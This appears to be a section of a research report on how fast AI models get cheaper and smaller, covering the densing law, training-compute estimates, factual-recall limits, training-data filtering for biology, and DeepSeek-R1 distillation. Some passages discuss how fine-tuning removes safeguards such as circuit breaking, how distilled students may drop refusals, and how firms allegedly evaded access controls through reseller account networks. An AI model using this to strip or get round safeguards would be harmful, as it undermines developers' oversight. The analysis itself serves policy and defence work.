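In the preprint, pruning and distillation usually lowered a model's density. The team looked at several models that Meta and Nvidia had made by pruning and distilling Llama-3.1-8B, and at two smaller Gemma 2 models that Google had distilled from the 27-billion-parameter version. Only Gemma-2-9B was denser than its original. In the other cases, effective size shrank by a larger proportion than actual size. The researchers suspect that the developers didn't train the smaller models for long enough after shrinking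 them.

These results suggest that someone with the weights of a large model can't count on an easy way to shrink it and keep its abilities, though they cover only a handful of models from 2024 and don't show that compression can't work. Most of the gains in density came from better training, which takes data and skill as well as a copy of the weights.

### The 142-fold figure on the same scale

If density doubles every 3.5 months, the parameters needed for a given score fall about 11-fold a year. Stanford's 142-fold figure, which starts from PaLM, works out to a similar 12-fold a year, but starting from Chinchilla gives only about 4-fold a year.

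The two sources disagree mostly because they start at different dates. From LLaMA-65B to Phi-3-mini, the parameters needed for a given score halved every 3.4 months, and the Tsinghua data start in the same month as LLaMA. The sources therefore agree quite well about this period, but the decline was much slower in the year before it. They aren't independent, though, since both rely on MMLU and include the LLaMA and Phi models.

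### Training compute: from 3-fold to 60-fold a year

Estimates of how fast the *training compute* needed for a given level of capability has fallen vary more. The standard reference is a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. It covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed halved about every eight months, which means it fell to about a third each year. The study looked only at pre-training, the long main phase in which a model learns to predict text.

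Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about 6-fold. Most benchmarks saturate too quickly to show a long trend, so they combined 38 of them into one capability scale and placed 179 models on it. They then assumed that, for models built with the same methods and data,

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability a developer gains from more compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's models, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, because the models within each family differ mainly in the compute used to train them. The average k was 0.168. For frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

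The estimate depends almost entirely on k. If extra compute helps only a little, better methods must account for more of the improvement. LLaMA 2 gives a k of 0.20 and a yearly factor of 4, while LLaMA 3.1 gives 0.12 and a factor of 20, but each family contains just four models. Ho and colleagues trust the LLaMA 3.1 figure less than the others but found no good reason to drop it. Their full range runs from no improvement to 50-fold.

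The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He skipped the modelling and grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on an index of ten benchmarks. For each level of capability, he listed the successive records for the least training compute and fitted a line through them. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line. An average weighted toward the levels with better data gave a 57-fold annual fall, which he rounds to 60.

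The lines range from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year, and some rest on two or three models. The steepest starts with Grok 3, for which xAI used an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less. The line is so steep because Grok 3, like PaLM, used far more compute than its score required, not because the field made that much progress in a week. Scher found that the line stayed steep without Grok 3, but after considering other studies, his best guess is 20-fold a year, which is lower than his headline estimate. He gives an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 200-fold.

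Scher was also measuring something different, which he calls *catch-up* progress. This is how quickly other developers can reach a capability with fewer resources once one developer has reached it. Unlike developers at the frontier, those catching up already know that the capability is achievable and can train on text generated by the model they are chasing. The catch-up rate is more relevant to nonproliferation, but part of this progress would disappear if nobody could use the leading models.

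### Why some researchers doubt the training figures

In February 2026, Ho reviewed these estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess, which he treats as rough, is now about 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. He doubts that better algorithms are the main cause. GPT-2 (2019) and DeepSeek-V3 (late 2024) came out almost six years apart. At 10-fold a year, methods would have become about a million times more efficient in that time, but the two designs don't look different enough to explain that. He thinks better training data accounts for much of the gap.

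Scale may account for more of it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach of MIT and his co-authors trained small models with old and new designs, including the LSTM, the usual design for language models until about 2017, and the Transformer, which replaced it. The Transformer's advantage grows with scale. According to Epoch AI's review, it was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The researchers attribute most of the measured progress from 2017 to 2023 to two changes that matter more at larger scale, the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule for balancing parameters and training text.

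If these findings are right, part of developers' progress came from two old ideas that help more as budgets grow, and the trend could slow if budgets stop growing. Someone with a small cluster would also benefit less from these changes than the published rates imply. But the evidence is thin, because the largest experiments used 10¹⁸ FLOP and the conclusions concern runs a hundred thousand times larger.

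An essay from the same month, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, goes further. Its author, who admits to no experience training language models, estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, total less than 10-fold, which would be only about 30 percent a year. As a check, the essay looks at nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, nearly 600 times less. The author guesses that this breaks down into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from better data. The total is more reliable than the split, because both models exist and their costs are known. Even with cheaper hardware included, the cost halved every nine months,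 far slower than 60-fold a year.

### The price of an answer

Customers care more about what a model costs to use than how many parameters it has. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected prices from April 2024 to October 2025 and calculated the cost of running each model through a whole benchmark. This is better than comparing prices per token, because a reasoning model with a low price per token can still be expensive per answer. The cost of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year.

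Some of that came from cheaper chips and from companies cutting their margins. To remove the effect of margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which any company can host and sell, so competition should keep prices near cost. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices. This left a fall of about 3-fold a year, which is their estimate of how fast the computation needed to produce an answer is falling.

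How fast prices fall depends heavily on the score. On GPQA Diamond, the price of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold. The newest capabilities seem to get cheaper fastest, so a dangerous capability may not stay expensive for long after it first appears. However, the first model to reach a score is often wastefully expensive, which exaggerates the price drop over the following year.

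The essay on algorithmic progress proposes distillation as the main reason for the 3-fold fall, because small models trained on the best models' outputs improve as those models do. This is plausible but hard to reconcile with the Tsinghua finding that distilled models usually had lower density than their originals, though developers may have become better at distillation since 2024.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines the 3-fold figure with three training-based estimates and gets about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2- to 6-fold for algorithmic efficiency. Both are well below Ho's latest guess.

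### Why the rates differ

| What falls, for a fixed score or capability | Estimate from | Fall per year | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, best open-weight models, 2023–2025 | Tsinghua University | 11-fold | 3.5 months |
| Parameters, 60 percent on MMLU, from PaLM | Stanford HAI | 12-fold | 3.4 months |
| Parameters, 60 percent on MMLU, from Chinchilla | corrected starting point | 4-fold | 6 months |
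| Training compute, 2012–2023 | Ho's 2024 study | 3-fold | 8 months |
| Training compute, frontier models | Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6-fold | 4.6 months |
| Training compute, catch-up, 2023–2025 | MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 3 months |
| Price of running a benchmark | Gundlach and colleagues | 5- to 10-fold | 3.6 to 5.2 months |
| Computation per benchmark run | Gundlach and colleagues | 3-fold | 7.6 months |

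The densing law and the older training estimate can both be right if developers keep lengthening their training runs, as they did during this period. Training compute is proportional to parameters times training tokens. If the parameters needed for a score fall 11-fold in a year while developers train on four times as much text, the training compute for that score falls a little less than 3-fold.

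The 11-fold fall in parameters and the 3-fold fall in computation per benchmark run are also compatible. In a dense model, computation per token falls in proportion to the number of parameters. But newer models often generate long reasoning before they answer, and the extra tokens offset much of that reduction.

MIRI's estimate is harder to reconcile with the others. For dense models, a 16-fold fall in training compute alongside an 11-fold fall in parameters would mean that developers were training on less text. Mixture-of-experts models could explain this, because their training compute depends on active parameters rather than total parameters. Scher's example is a pair of Alibaba models released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, outscored Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute. It has only 3 billion active parameters, but 30 billion in total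 compared with the older model's 72 billion, so its weights need a little less than half the memory. It also wrote so many more tokens per answer that each answer cost more.

How long a control on training runs would keep working depends heavily on which of these estimates is right. Suppose the controls would miss a run that used a hundredth of the compute needed to train a dangerous model today. If the compute needed fell 3-fold a year, it would take just over four years before someone could train an equivalent model unnoticed. At 10-fold it would take two years, and at 60-fold less than fourteen months. *The Closing Window* (2026), which uses the same range of 3- to 60-fold, warns that controls on compute would probably stop working altogether if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

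If a model has a hundred times more parameters than a laptop's memory can hold, the same calculation gives about two years until an equivalent model fits, provided the densing law continues to hold. At the slower rate measured from Chinchilla, it would take a little over three years. Both figures assume that the number of parameters needed for dangerous abilities falls as fast as the number needed for a given exam score.

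## Incompressible Knowledge Probes: the facts small models still do not hold

How soon a model with a dangerous ability can run on a laptop depends on whether the ability relies more on reasoning or on recall of obscure facts. Models have needed fewer and fewer parameters to reason, but not to recall such facts. A model released in 2026 correctly answers about as many questions on little-known towns and researchers as a model of the same size from 2023.

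### Why some facts take up space

A model that has learned to multiply can compute the product of two numbers that never appeared together in its training text, but however capable it is, it cannot work out the year Eliot, Maine, was founded (1810). That year has to be stored in its parameters unless someone puts it in the prompt.

Picking out one of K equally likely answers takes log₂ K bits. *The Cost of Compression* (Wang, Xu and Guo, 2026) uses the example of questions with ten possible answers. Each answer takes 3.32 bits, so a 160-bit memory holds about 48 answers. A founding year takes about 9 bits if there are 500 plausible years.

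A model that has seen more facts than it has room for will get some of them wrong. Wang and colleagues prove a lower limit on the error:

error ≥ (M / N) × δ(B / M) + (1 − M / N) × (1 − 1 / K)

N is the number of possible questions, M is the number whose answers appeared in training, and B is the memory in bits. The function δ gives the lowest possible error rate with B / M bits per fact. The first term covers answers that appeared in training but were stored too roughly, and the second covers answers that did not appear and have to be guessed. With ten possible answers and 1 bit per fact instead of the 3.32 needed to store each answer exactly, even the best possible system is wrong on 42 percent of the facts that appeared in training.

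The proof assumes random answers, but real knowledge has more structure. For example, a model can work out a person's age at any later event from their birth year. Reasoning therefore reduces the number of separate facts a model has to store, but each remaining fact takes just as much space to store.

### About 2 bits per parameter

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much a model can store by training models on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They picked nearly all of these details at random, so a model could not work them out. They then used each model's accuracy to calculate the smallest number of bits it must have stored.

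Models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. They could answer questions about these facts, not just recite the original sentences.

At 2 bits per parameter, a 3.8-billion-parameter model such as Phi-3-mini can hold at most 7.6 billion bits, or about 1 GB. That is enough for roughly 160 million of the invented biographies, which contain about 47 bits each. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate, very roughly, that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, so a model small enough to run on a phone could in principle hold more than half of it.

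Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, reported a higher figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter, which would raise the ceiling to 1.7 GB. They trained models on random strings and measured how much better the strings could be compressed with the model's help. This method counts everything a model has memorised, including meaningless sequences nobody would ask about. The models in their main capacity table also have fewer than 7 million parameters. 2 bits per parameter is probably the better guide for a model that has to answer questions.

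Allen-Zhu and Li found that quantizing a model to 8 bits didn't reduce how much knowledge it could store, but at 4 bits capacity fell to 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, the 1.9 GB version of Phi-3-mini could hold only about a third of a gigabyte of facts. Going from 8 bits to 4 halves the file size and removes about two-thirds of the capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li tested only one quantization method, though, and a model that isn't storing as much as it can may lose less.

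Mixture-of-experts models lose much less capacity. A model with 32 experts used only 8.8 percent of its parameters for each token, yet an ordinary model with the same total number of parameters could store only 1.3 times as much knowledge. The number of facts a model can hold therefore depends mainly on its total parameters, and hence on the memory needed to store them.

Real models probably store far less than the ceiling. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, the capacity for useful facts that appeared 100 times fell 20-fold. Labeling the useful passages, as a web address labels a page from Wikipedia, reduced the loss to 2-fold.

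### From Oslo to Tadekho Hill

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a 2026 preprint by Bojie Li of the start-up Pine AI, tests how much factual knowledge real models have stored. Its 1,400 questions are sorted by obscurity into seven tiers of 200. An easy question asks for the capital of Norway. A harder one asks who composed the *Enigma Variations*, and one in the last tier asks which country contains the mountain Tadekho Hill (Canada).

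Bojie Li sorted the questions into tiers using six models, ranging from one with half a billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each question belongs to the tier of the smallest model that answered it correctly, and the last tier is for questions that all six got wrong. Some of the results are odd, such as the date of the Battle of Hastings being given as an example of a fact that requires between 7 and 32 billion parameters.

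After removing 89 ambiguous questions, Bojie Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 open-weight models, from 135 million parameters to 1.6 trillion:

accuracy ≈ 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points to a model's score, and size accounts for 91 percent of the variation in scores (R² = 0.910). This trend predicts that a typical model the size of Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) answers 33 percent of the questions, and one the size of PaLM (540 billion) answers 68 percent. Phi-3-mini and PaLM score about the same on MMLU.

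Extra reasoning can use more inference compute to search a model's memory more thoroughly, but it can't produce a fact the model never stored. In 30 pairs of models tested with and without extra reasoning, the average gain was only 2.3 points, and there was no benefit on the most obscure questions.

Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted scores better than active parameters, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) re-analysed the preprint's first version in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* and think this comparison exaggerates the difference. Active parameters vary little between these models, which leaves less variation for a fit to explain. The typical error in predicting a model's size was only about 13 percent larger for active parameters than for total parameters. The controlled experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li are better evidence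 that total parameters matter more.

### No clear improvement since 2023

Bojie Li then added the release date to the fit, using 100 open-weight models from September 2023 to June 2026:

accuracy = b₀ + b₁ × log₁₀(parameters in billions) + b₂ × months

The value of b₁ was 0.149. If the densing law applied to these questions, a model's effective size would double every 3.5 months, and accuracy at a fixed size would rise by 0.149 × log₁₀(2) / 3.5, or about 0.0129 a month, which is 15 percentage points a year. The measured rise was 0.0013 a month, or less than 2 points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

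There may still have been some improvement, since the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.0004 to 0.0033. The top of that range corresponds to effective size doubling every 14 months. At that rate, a model with a hundred times more parameters than a laptop can hold would take seven and a half years to shrink enough to fit. It would take about 19 years at the central estimate and two under the densing law.

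The preprint warrants some caution. Its only author, Bojie Li, has said that AI agents produced the first version in about four days and that it was posted without review. Sturb and LawrenceC found that the code scored models differently from how the text described, and they flagged about 9 percent of the questions as ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both problems cut the estimated size of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion. The revised preprint uses simpler scoring and gives a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, which is too wide to be very useful.

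The flat time trend has held up much better. Sturb and LawrenceC tried to overturn it by allowing for differences between companies and model families, leaving out reasoning versions, and changing the scoring, but the trend stayed close to zero every time.

Two weaknesses remain. First, Bojie Li discarded questions that a smaller model on the ladder answered and a larger one missed, because he took this as a sign that the question was ambiguous. This also removes some cases where the smaller model really did recall a fact that the larger one didn't, so the fit to size probably looks better than it should. Second, a model that refuses to answer gets no credit for facts it may have stored. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 21.5 points lower than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, largely because it declined to answer far more often. If newer open-weight models also refuse more, that could hide some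 progress.

### Whether this falsifies the densing law

Bojie Li overstates the result by describing it as a falsification of the densing law. The Tsinghua team fitted the law to tests of general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, and never claimed that it covered rare facts. Sturb and LawrenceC conclude that the law fails on this set of questions but not in general. The preprint itself describes the law as real for reasoning and following instructions.

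The two studies also use different statistics. The densing law follows the record-holders, while Bojie Li's line averages over all the models in his sample. In principle the records could rise while the average stayed flat. But he ran the same kind of fit on scores that companies had published for other tests, and some of those rose quickly:

| Test | Models | Variation explained by size (R²) | Gain per month at fixed size (points) |
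|---|---|---|---|
| Incompressible Knowledge Probes | 93 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 0.52 | 1.99 |

Averaging therefore doesn't explain the flat trend for obscure facts. The samples are small, especially for SimpleQA, but the order of the tests makes sense. Scores barely changed on tests of pure recall and changed fastest on the test that needs the most reasoning.

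MMLU falls in between because it tests both recall and reasoning, and better training can improve the reasoning without adding parameters. The 142-fold reduction from PaLM to Phi-3-mini therefore shows how much smaller a model can be at a similar exam score, not how much smaller it can be and still hold the same facts. Phi-3-mini's poor score on trivia is consistent with this. GPQA Diamond is even easier to misread, because a small model that scores well on its graduate science questions is good at reasoning about science but may still lack most of the details a specialist would know.

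### Small models have room for chosen facts

A small model can hold rare knowledge. If each of Bojie Li's 1,400 answers took 9 bits, together they would take 12,600 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, that is about 6,300 parameters, or less than two millionths of Phi-3-mini's total.

Small models miss these answers because they are among millions of equally obscure facts that each appear only rarely in ordinary training text. Bojie Li found that recall depends on how often the particular fact appears. A famous bridge may appear in thousands of documents, but few of them give its opening year, so models recall the name more easily than the date.

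A developer who chooses the training text can change which facts appear often. A model trained narrowly on one subject uses less of its capacity on irrelevant text, and the developer can repeat the important facts in many different wordings. The developer still needs the source documents and enough skill to train the model well. The storage limit restricts how much a small model can hold in total, but a dangerous subject might need only a small part of that.

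*Retrieval* avoids the storage problem. A program searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the prompt, so the model can read the answer instead of recalling it. English Wikipedia has about 4.5 billion words, or about 27 GB of text at six characters per word. That is far more than Phi-3-mini could memorise, but it fits easily on a phone.

Retrieval takes some extra inference compute. Phi-3-mini needs about 7.6 trillion operations to read a 1,000-token passage, which is trivial for modern hardware. But retrieval can only supply what someone has written down, the search has to find the right passage, and models get less reliable as prompts get longer and more complicated. A user who doesn't know the subject may also not notice when the passage is wrong.

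### Removing dangerous facts before training

The same reasoning suggests a defence. If a model can't work out a fact, a developer can keep the model from learning it by leaving it out of the training text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats.

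The filter first searched every document for terms on a list. The strictest version removed any document with at least two of those terms, which was about 8 percent of the documents in the main phase of training. A milder version sent some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, which restored those containing harmless biology. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the compute used for training.

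The team measured what the models had learned with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing, so the researchers dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side.

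The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Filtering did not lower their scores on unrelated subjects or common-sense tests. It reduced scores on the ordinary multiple-choice questions less than *circuit breaking* did. Circuit breaking is extra training, after the main run, that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text.

Filtering did best when the researchers tried to teach the models the knowledge that had been filtered out. The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related scientific text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. Circuit breaking quickly wore off even when the further training used harmless encyclopedia articles, which had no effect on the filtered models. This matters for open-weight models because people often retrain them for ordinary purposes and could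 accidentally remove a safeguard.

Filtering did not protect against information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues made 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, designed to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read, which a useful model needs.

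Circuit breaking helped here because it interferes with how the model processes such text, wherever the text comes from. Combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall. However, no tested defence withstood further training combined with supplied documents.

The researchers point out that if a search tool can find the information, a person could find it without the model, so the model may add little. That is reassuring when the answer is a single sentence in an abstract, but less so when the user wouldn't understand the documents or would need weeks to put them together. A company that runs a filtered model on its own servers could connect it to a specialist database for trusted users only, whereas users of an open-weight model can supply whatever documents they have.

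The team also tried adding deliberately false biology to the training text, hoping to make the real facts harder to learn later. This often raised the models' test scores instead. The researchers suspect that even false text made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

These results come from fairly weak models, trained on 550 billion tokens, and from a test that is only a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The further training used 300 million tokens, about 1/1,800 of the original amount, so a group with more money and the right documents could go well beyond what the team tried. Filtering depends on the model being unable to derive the removed facts, so it may also work less well on stronger models, which reason better and may be able to work out more of those facts from general biology.

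## DeepSeek-R1: passing a large model's abilities to small ones

Reasoning ability is much easier to transfer from a large model to a small one than knowledge of obscure facts. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion total and 37 billion active parameters that writes out long reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek also released six smaller models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It made them by further training open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions generated with R1.

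R1 scored 71.5 percent on GPQA Diamond, the graduate science test, according to Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*. Epoch AI lists these scores for smaller models:

| Model | Parameters | Source of the reasoning examples | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 32 billion | none | 47 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | R1 | 62 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | R1 | 48 |
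| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | R1, May 2025 update | 61 |
| s1-32B | 32 billion | Google's Gemini | 59.6 |
| s1.1-32B | 32 billion | R1 | 63.6 |

The 32-billion-parameter version has about a twentieth of R1's parameters, but it closed three-fifths of the gap between an ordinary Qwen model of its size and R1. The 48 percent for the 14-billion version is probably too low, because that model tied with the 32-billion version on MMLU-Pro and scored 59.1 percent on GPQA Diamond in DeepSeek's own test. Four months later, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the updated R1's outputs almost matched the 32-billion version. It also started from a newer Qwen model, so the better training examples explain only part of the improvement.

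The Tsinghua team had found that compressed models from 2024 usually had a lower density than their originals. The 32-billion-parameter R1 model, however, gained density because its score rose while its size stayed the same.

### How a student learns from a teacher

In distillation, researchers call the large model the teacher and the small one the student. The developer sends the teacher a large set of questions, usually discards the worst answers, and trains the student to predict the remaining text one token at a time. For each token, the penalty is

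loss = −ln(probability the student gave to the teacher's token)

If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.3. Training that raises the probability to 0.5 cuts the loss to 0.69. After training on many solutions, the student reproduces the teacher's problem-solving patterns, such as checking a result or starting again with a different method.

An older form of distillation trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Each example then carries more information, but the developer needs the teacher's weights or a service that reveals the probabilities. DeepSeek trained its small models on text alone, and anyone who can query a model can collect the text it produces.

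### Reinforcement learning without a teacher

DeepSeek first taught a large model to reason by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries many answers and training favours the ones that earn a reward. This model, R1-Zero, wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program rewarded those with a correct final result. (It gave equal weight to a second reward, for using the required format.) Each answer then received a score relative to the others:

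advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the correctness reward alone gives each right answer an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers in total. Over that run, its score on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers also grew steadily longer, although nobody had shown it how to reason. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added more training stages to produce R1.

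DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model directly with reinforcement learning, for more than 10,000 steps. This model scored 47.0 percent on AIME 2024 and 55.0 percent on GPQA Diamond, compared with 72.6 and 62.1 percent for the distilled model of the same size.

The advantage formula suggests one reason. If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. A small model that solves a hard problem once in a hundred attempts will get all 16 wrong about 85 percent of the time. A teacher's solution gives the student something to learn at every token, even if the student would rarely have solved the problem alone.

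The comparison used one starting model, and reinforcement learning may do better on a stronger one. With distillation, a developer still has to pay to train the teacher, but many others can then benefit.

### One thousand examples

DeepSeek may have needed far fewer than its 800,000 examples for some tasks. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to turn an ordinary model into a reasoning model. They collected 59,029 questions, many of them mathematical, from 16 sources and had Google's Gemini write reasoning and an answer for each. They discarded badly formatted examples and questions that either of two Qwen models could already solve. They then picked a final set of 1,000 examples across 50 subjects, favouring those with long reasoning.

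Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on this set took 26 minutes on 16 data-centre chips. The resulting model, s1-32B, scored within about five questions of R1's 32-billion-parameter student on GPQA Diamond, although DeepSeek had used 800 times as many examples. The larger set helped much more on AIME 2024, where DeepSeek's student scored 72.6 percent and s1-32B scored 56.7 percent.

The choice of examples mattered more than their number. Training on 1,000 random examples instead of the chosen 1,000 gave a much worse model on AIME, and training on all 59,000 gave no substantial improvement over the chosen set. An automatic grader judged only 53.6 percent of the chosen solutions correct, so the student was evidently learning how to work through a problem more than the right answers. *s1.1*, a later version described in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), was trained on R1's reasoning instead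 of Gemini's and scored 4 points higher on GPQA Diamond.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes from the success with 1,000 examples that the ability to reason was already latent in the original model's weights. If so, distillation mostly brings out an ability the model gained in pre-training. At the chip speed assumed earlier for Phi-3-mini, the s1 run took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 1/7,500 of Phi-3-mini's training compute. That figure excludes the far larger amount of compute Alibaba used to train the Qwen model before giving the weights away.

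### Longer answers from smaller models

Distilled reasoning models also score higher because they write more before they answer. Muennighoff and colleagues tested this by controlling the length of s1-32B's reasoning. When the model was about to end its reasoning, their program prevented it and added the word "Wait", which often led the model to recheck its work and correct a mistake. This raised its score on AIME 2024 from 50 to 57 percent, or two more problems out of 30, using about 7,300 tokens per problem. The gains levelled off after six extensions, and extending the reasoning too many times sent the model into repetitive loops.

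Because of the extra tokens, a small model can use more computation per answer than a large one. At 2 operations per active parameter for each token, a dense 32-billion-parameter model that writes 10,000 tokens uses about 6.4 × 10¹⁴ operations. A dense 500-billion-parameter model that writes 500 tokens uses 5 × 10¹⁴, even though it has more than 15 times as many parameters.

The 32-billion-parameter student distilled from R1 is much easier to store than R1 but needs almost as much computation to run. At 4 bits per parameter, R1's weights take up about 336 GB and the student's only 16 GB. But R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and the student uses 32 billion, so the student saves only about 14 percent of the arithmetic per token. It loses that saving if it writes a sixth more tokens than R1.

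People need enough memory to run a model, but having less compute for inference mostly means they wait longer for answers. If a home computer generates 20 tokens per second, an invented but plausible speed, a 10,000-token answer takes a little over eight minutes. That would hardly deter someone with one important question, but it would slow down anyone who needed thousands of answers.

### What the students don't learn

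A distilled model has no more room for obscure facts than any other model of its size, and worked mathematics solutions would teach it few such facts. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 reasoning models, including distilled versions of R1, and found that longer reasoning is not yet an effective way to improve performance on tasks that rely heavily on factual knowledge.

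Students also can't learn skills that the teacher lacks or that the examples leave out. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took too long to run, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that R1 was only modestly better at it than DeepSeek's earlier model. A high score in competition mathematics is therefore weak evidence that a student can do long practical tasks. Epoch AI cautions that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks.

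Refusals may not carry over either. A student trained on mathematics and programming solutions gets few examples of its teacher declining harmful requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns that models distilled without permission are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible, but the company offers no test of it, and a developer could add safeguards of its own.

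### Copying an ability without stealing the weights

Securing a model's weights doesn't protect its abilities if outsiders can collect enough of its answers to train another model. With an open-weight model such as R1, anyone with the hardware can privately generate examples and use them to train many small models, and DeepSeek has no way to stop them.

A company that keeps its weights private has more control, because it sees every request and can close accounts. But repeating the s1.1 experiment would take only 1,000 requests, since the questions are public, and the company could easily mistake them for ordinary use.

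The risk is smaller for abilities that the provider refuses to share. If its filters block answers about making a pathogen, those answers can't become training examples. *s1* also dealt mainly with reasoning in mathematics and science, where the student already had a good foundation, so it doesn't show that 1,000 examples could teach a dangerous skill to a model that knows little about the subject.

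### The accusations of 2026

American companies say that Chinese competitors have been distilling their models on a far larger scale. On 12 February 2026, OpenAI wrote to a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese firms were using "third-party routers" to get around its access restrictions, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. OpenAI also alleged that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation. DeepSeek and its parent company didn't immediately respond to Reuters, according to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*.

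Eleven days later, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that Anthropic published higher figures and accused more companies in September.

| Company | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 |
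|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | accused, no figure listed here |
| Alibaba | not accused | over 151 million, May to July |
| Zhipu | not accused | over 3.4 million, June to July |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It says the companies went through resellers that spread requests over large networks of accounts and replaced each account Anthropic closed. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new version within 24 hours.

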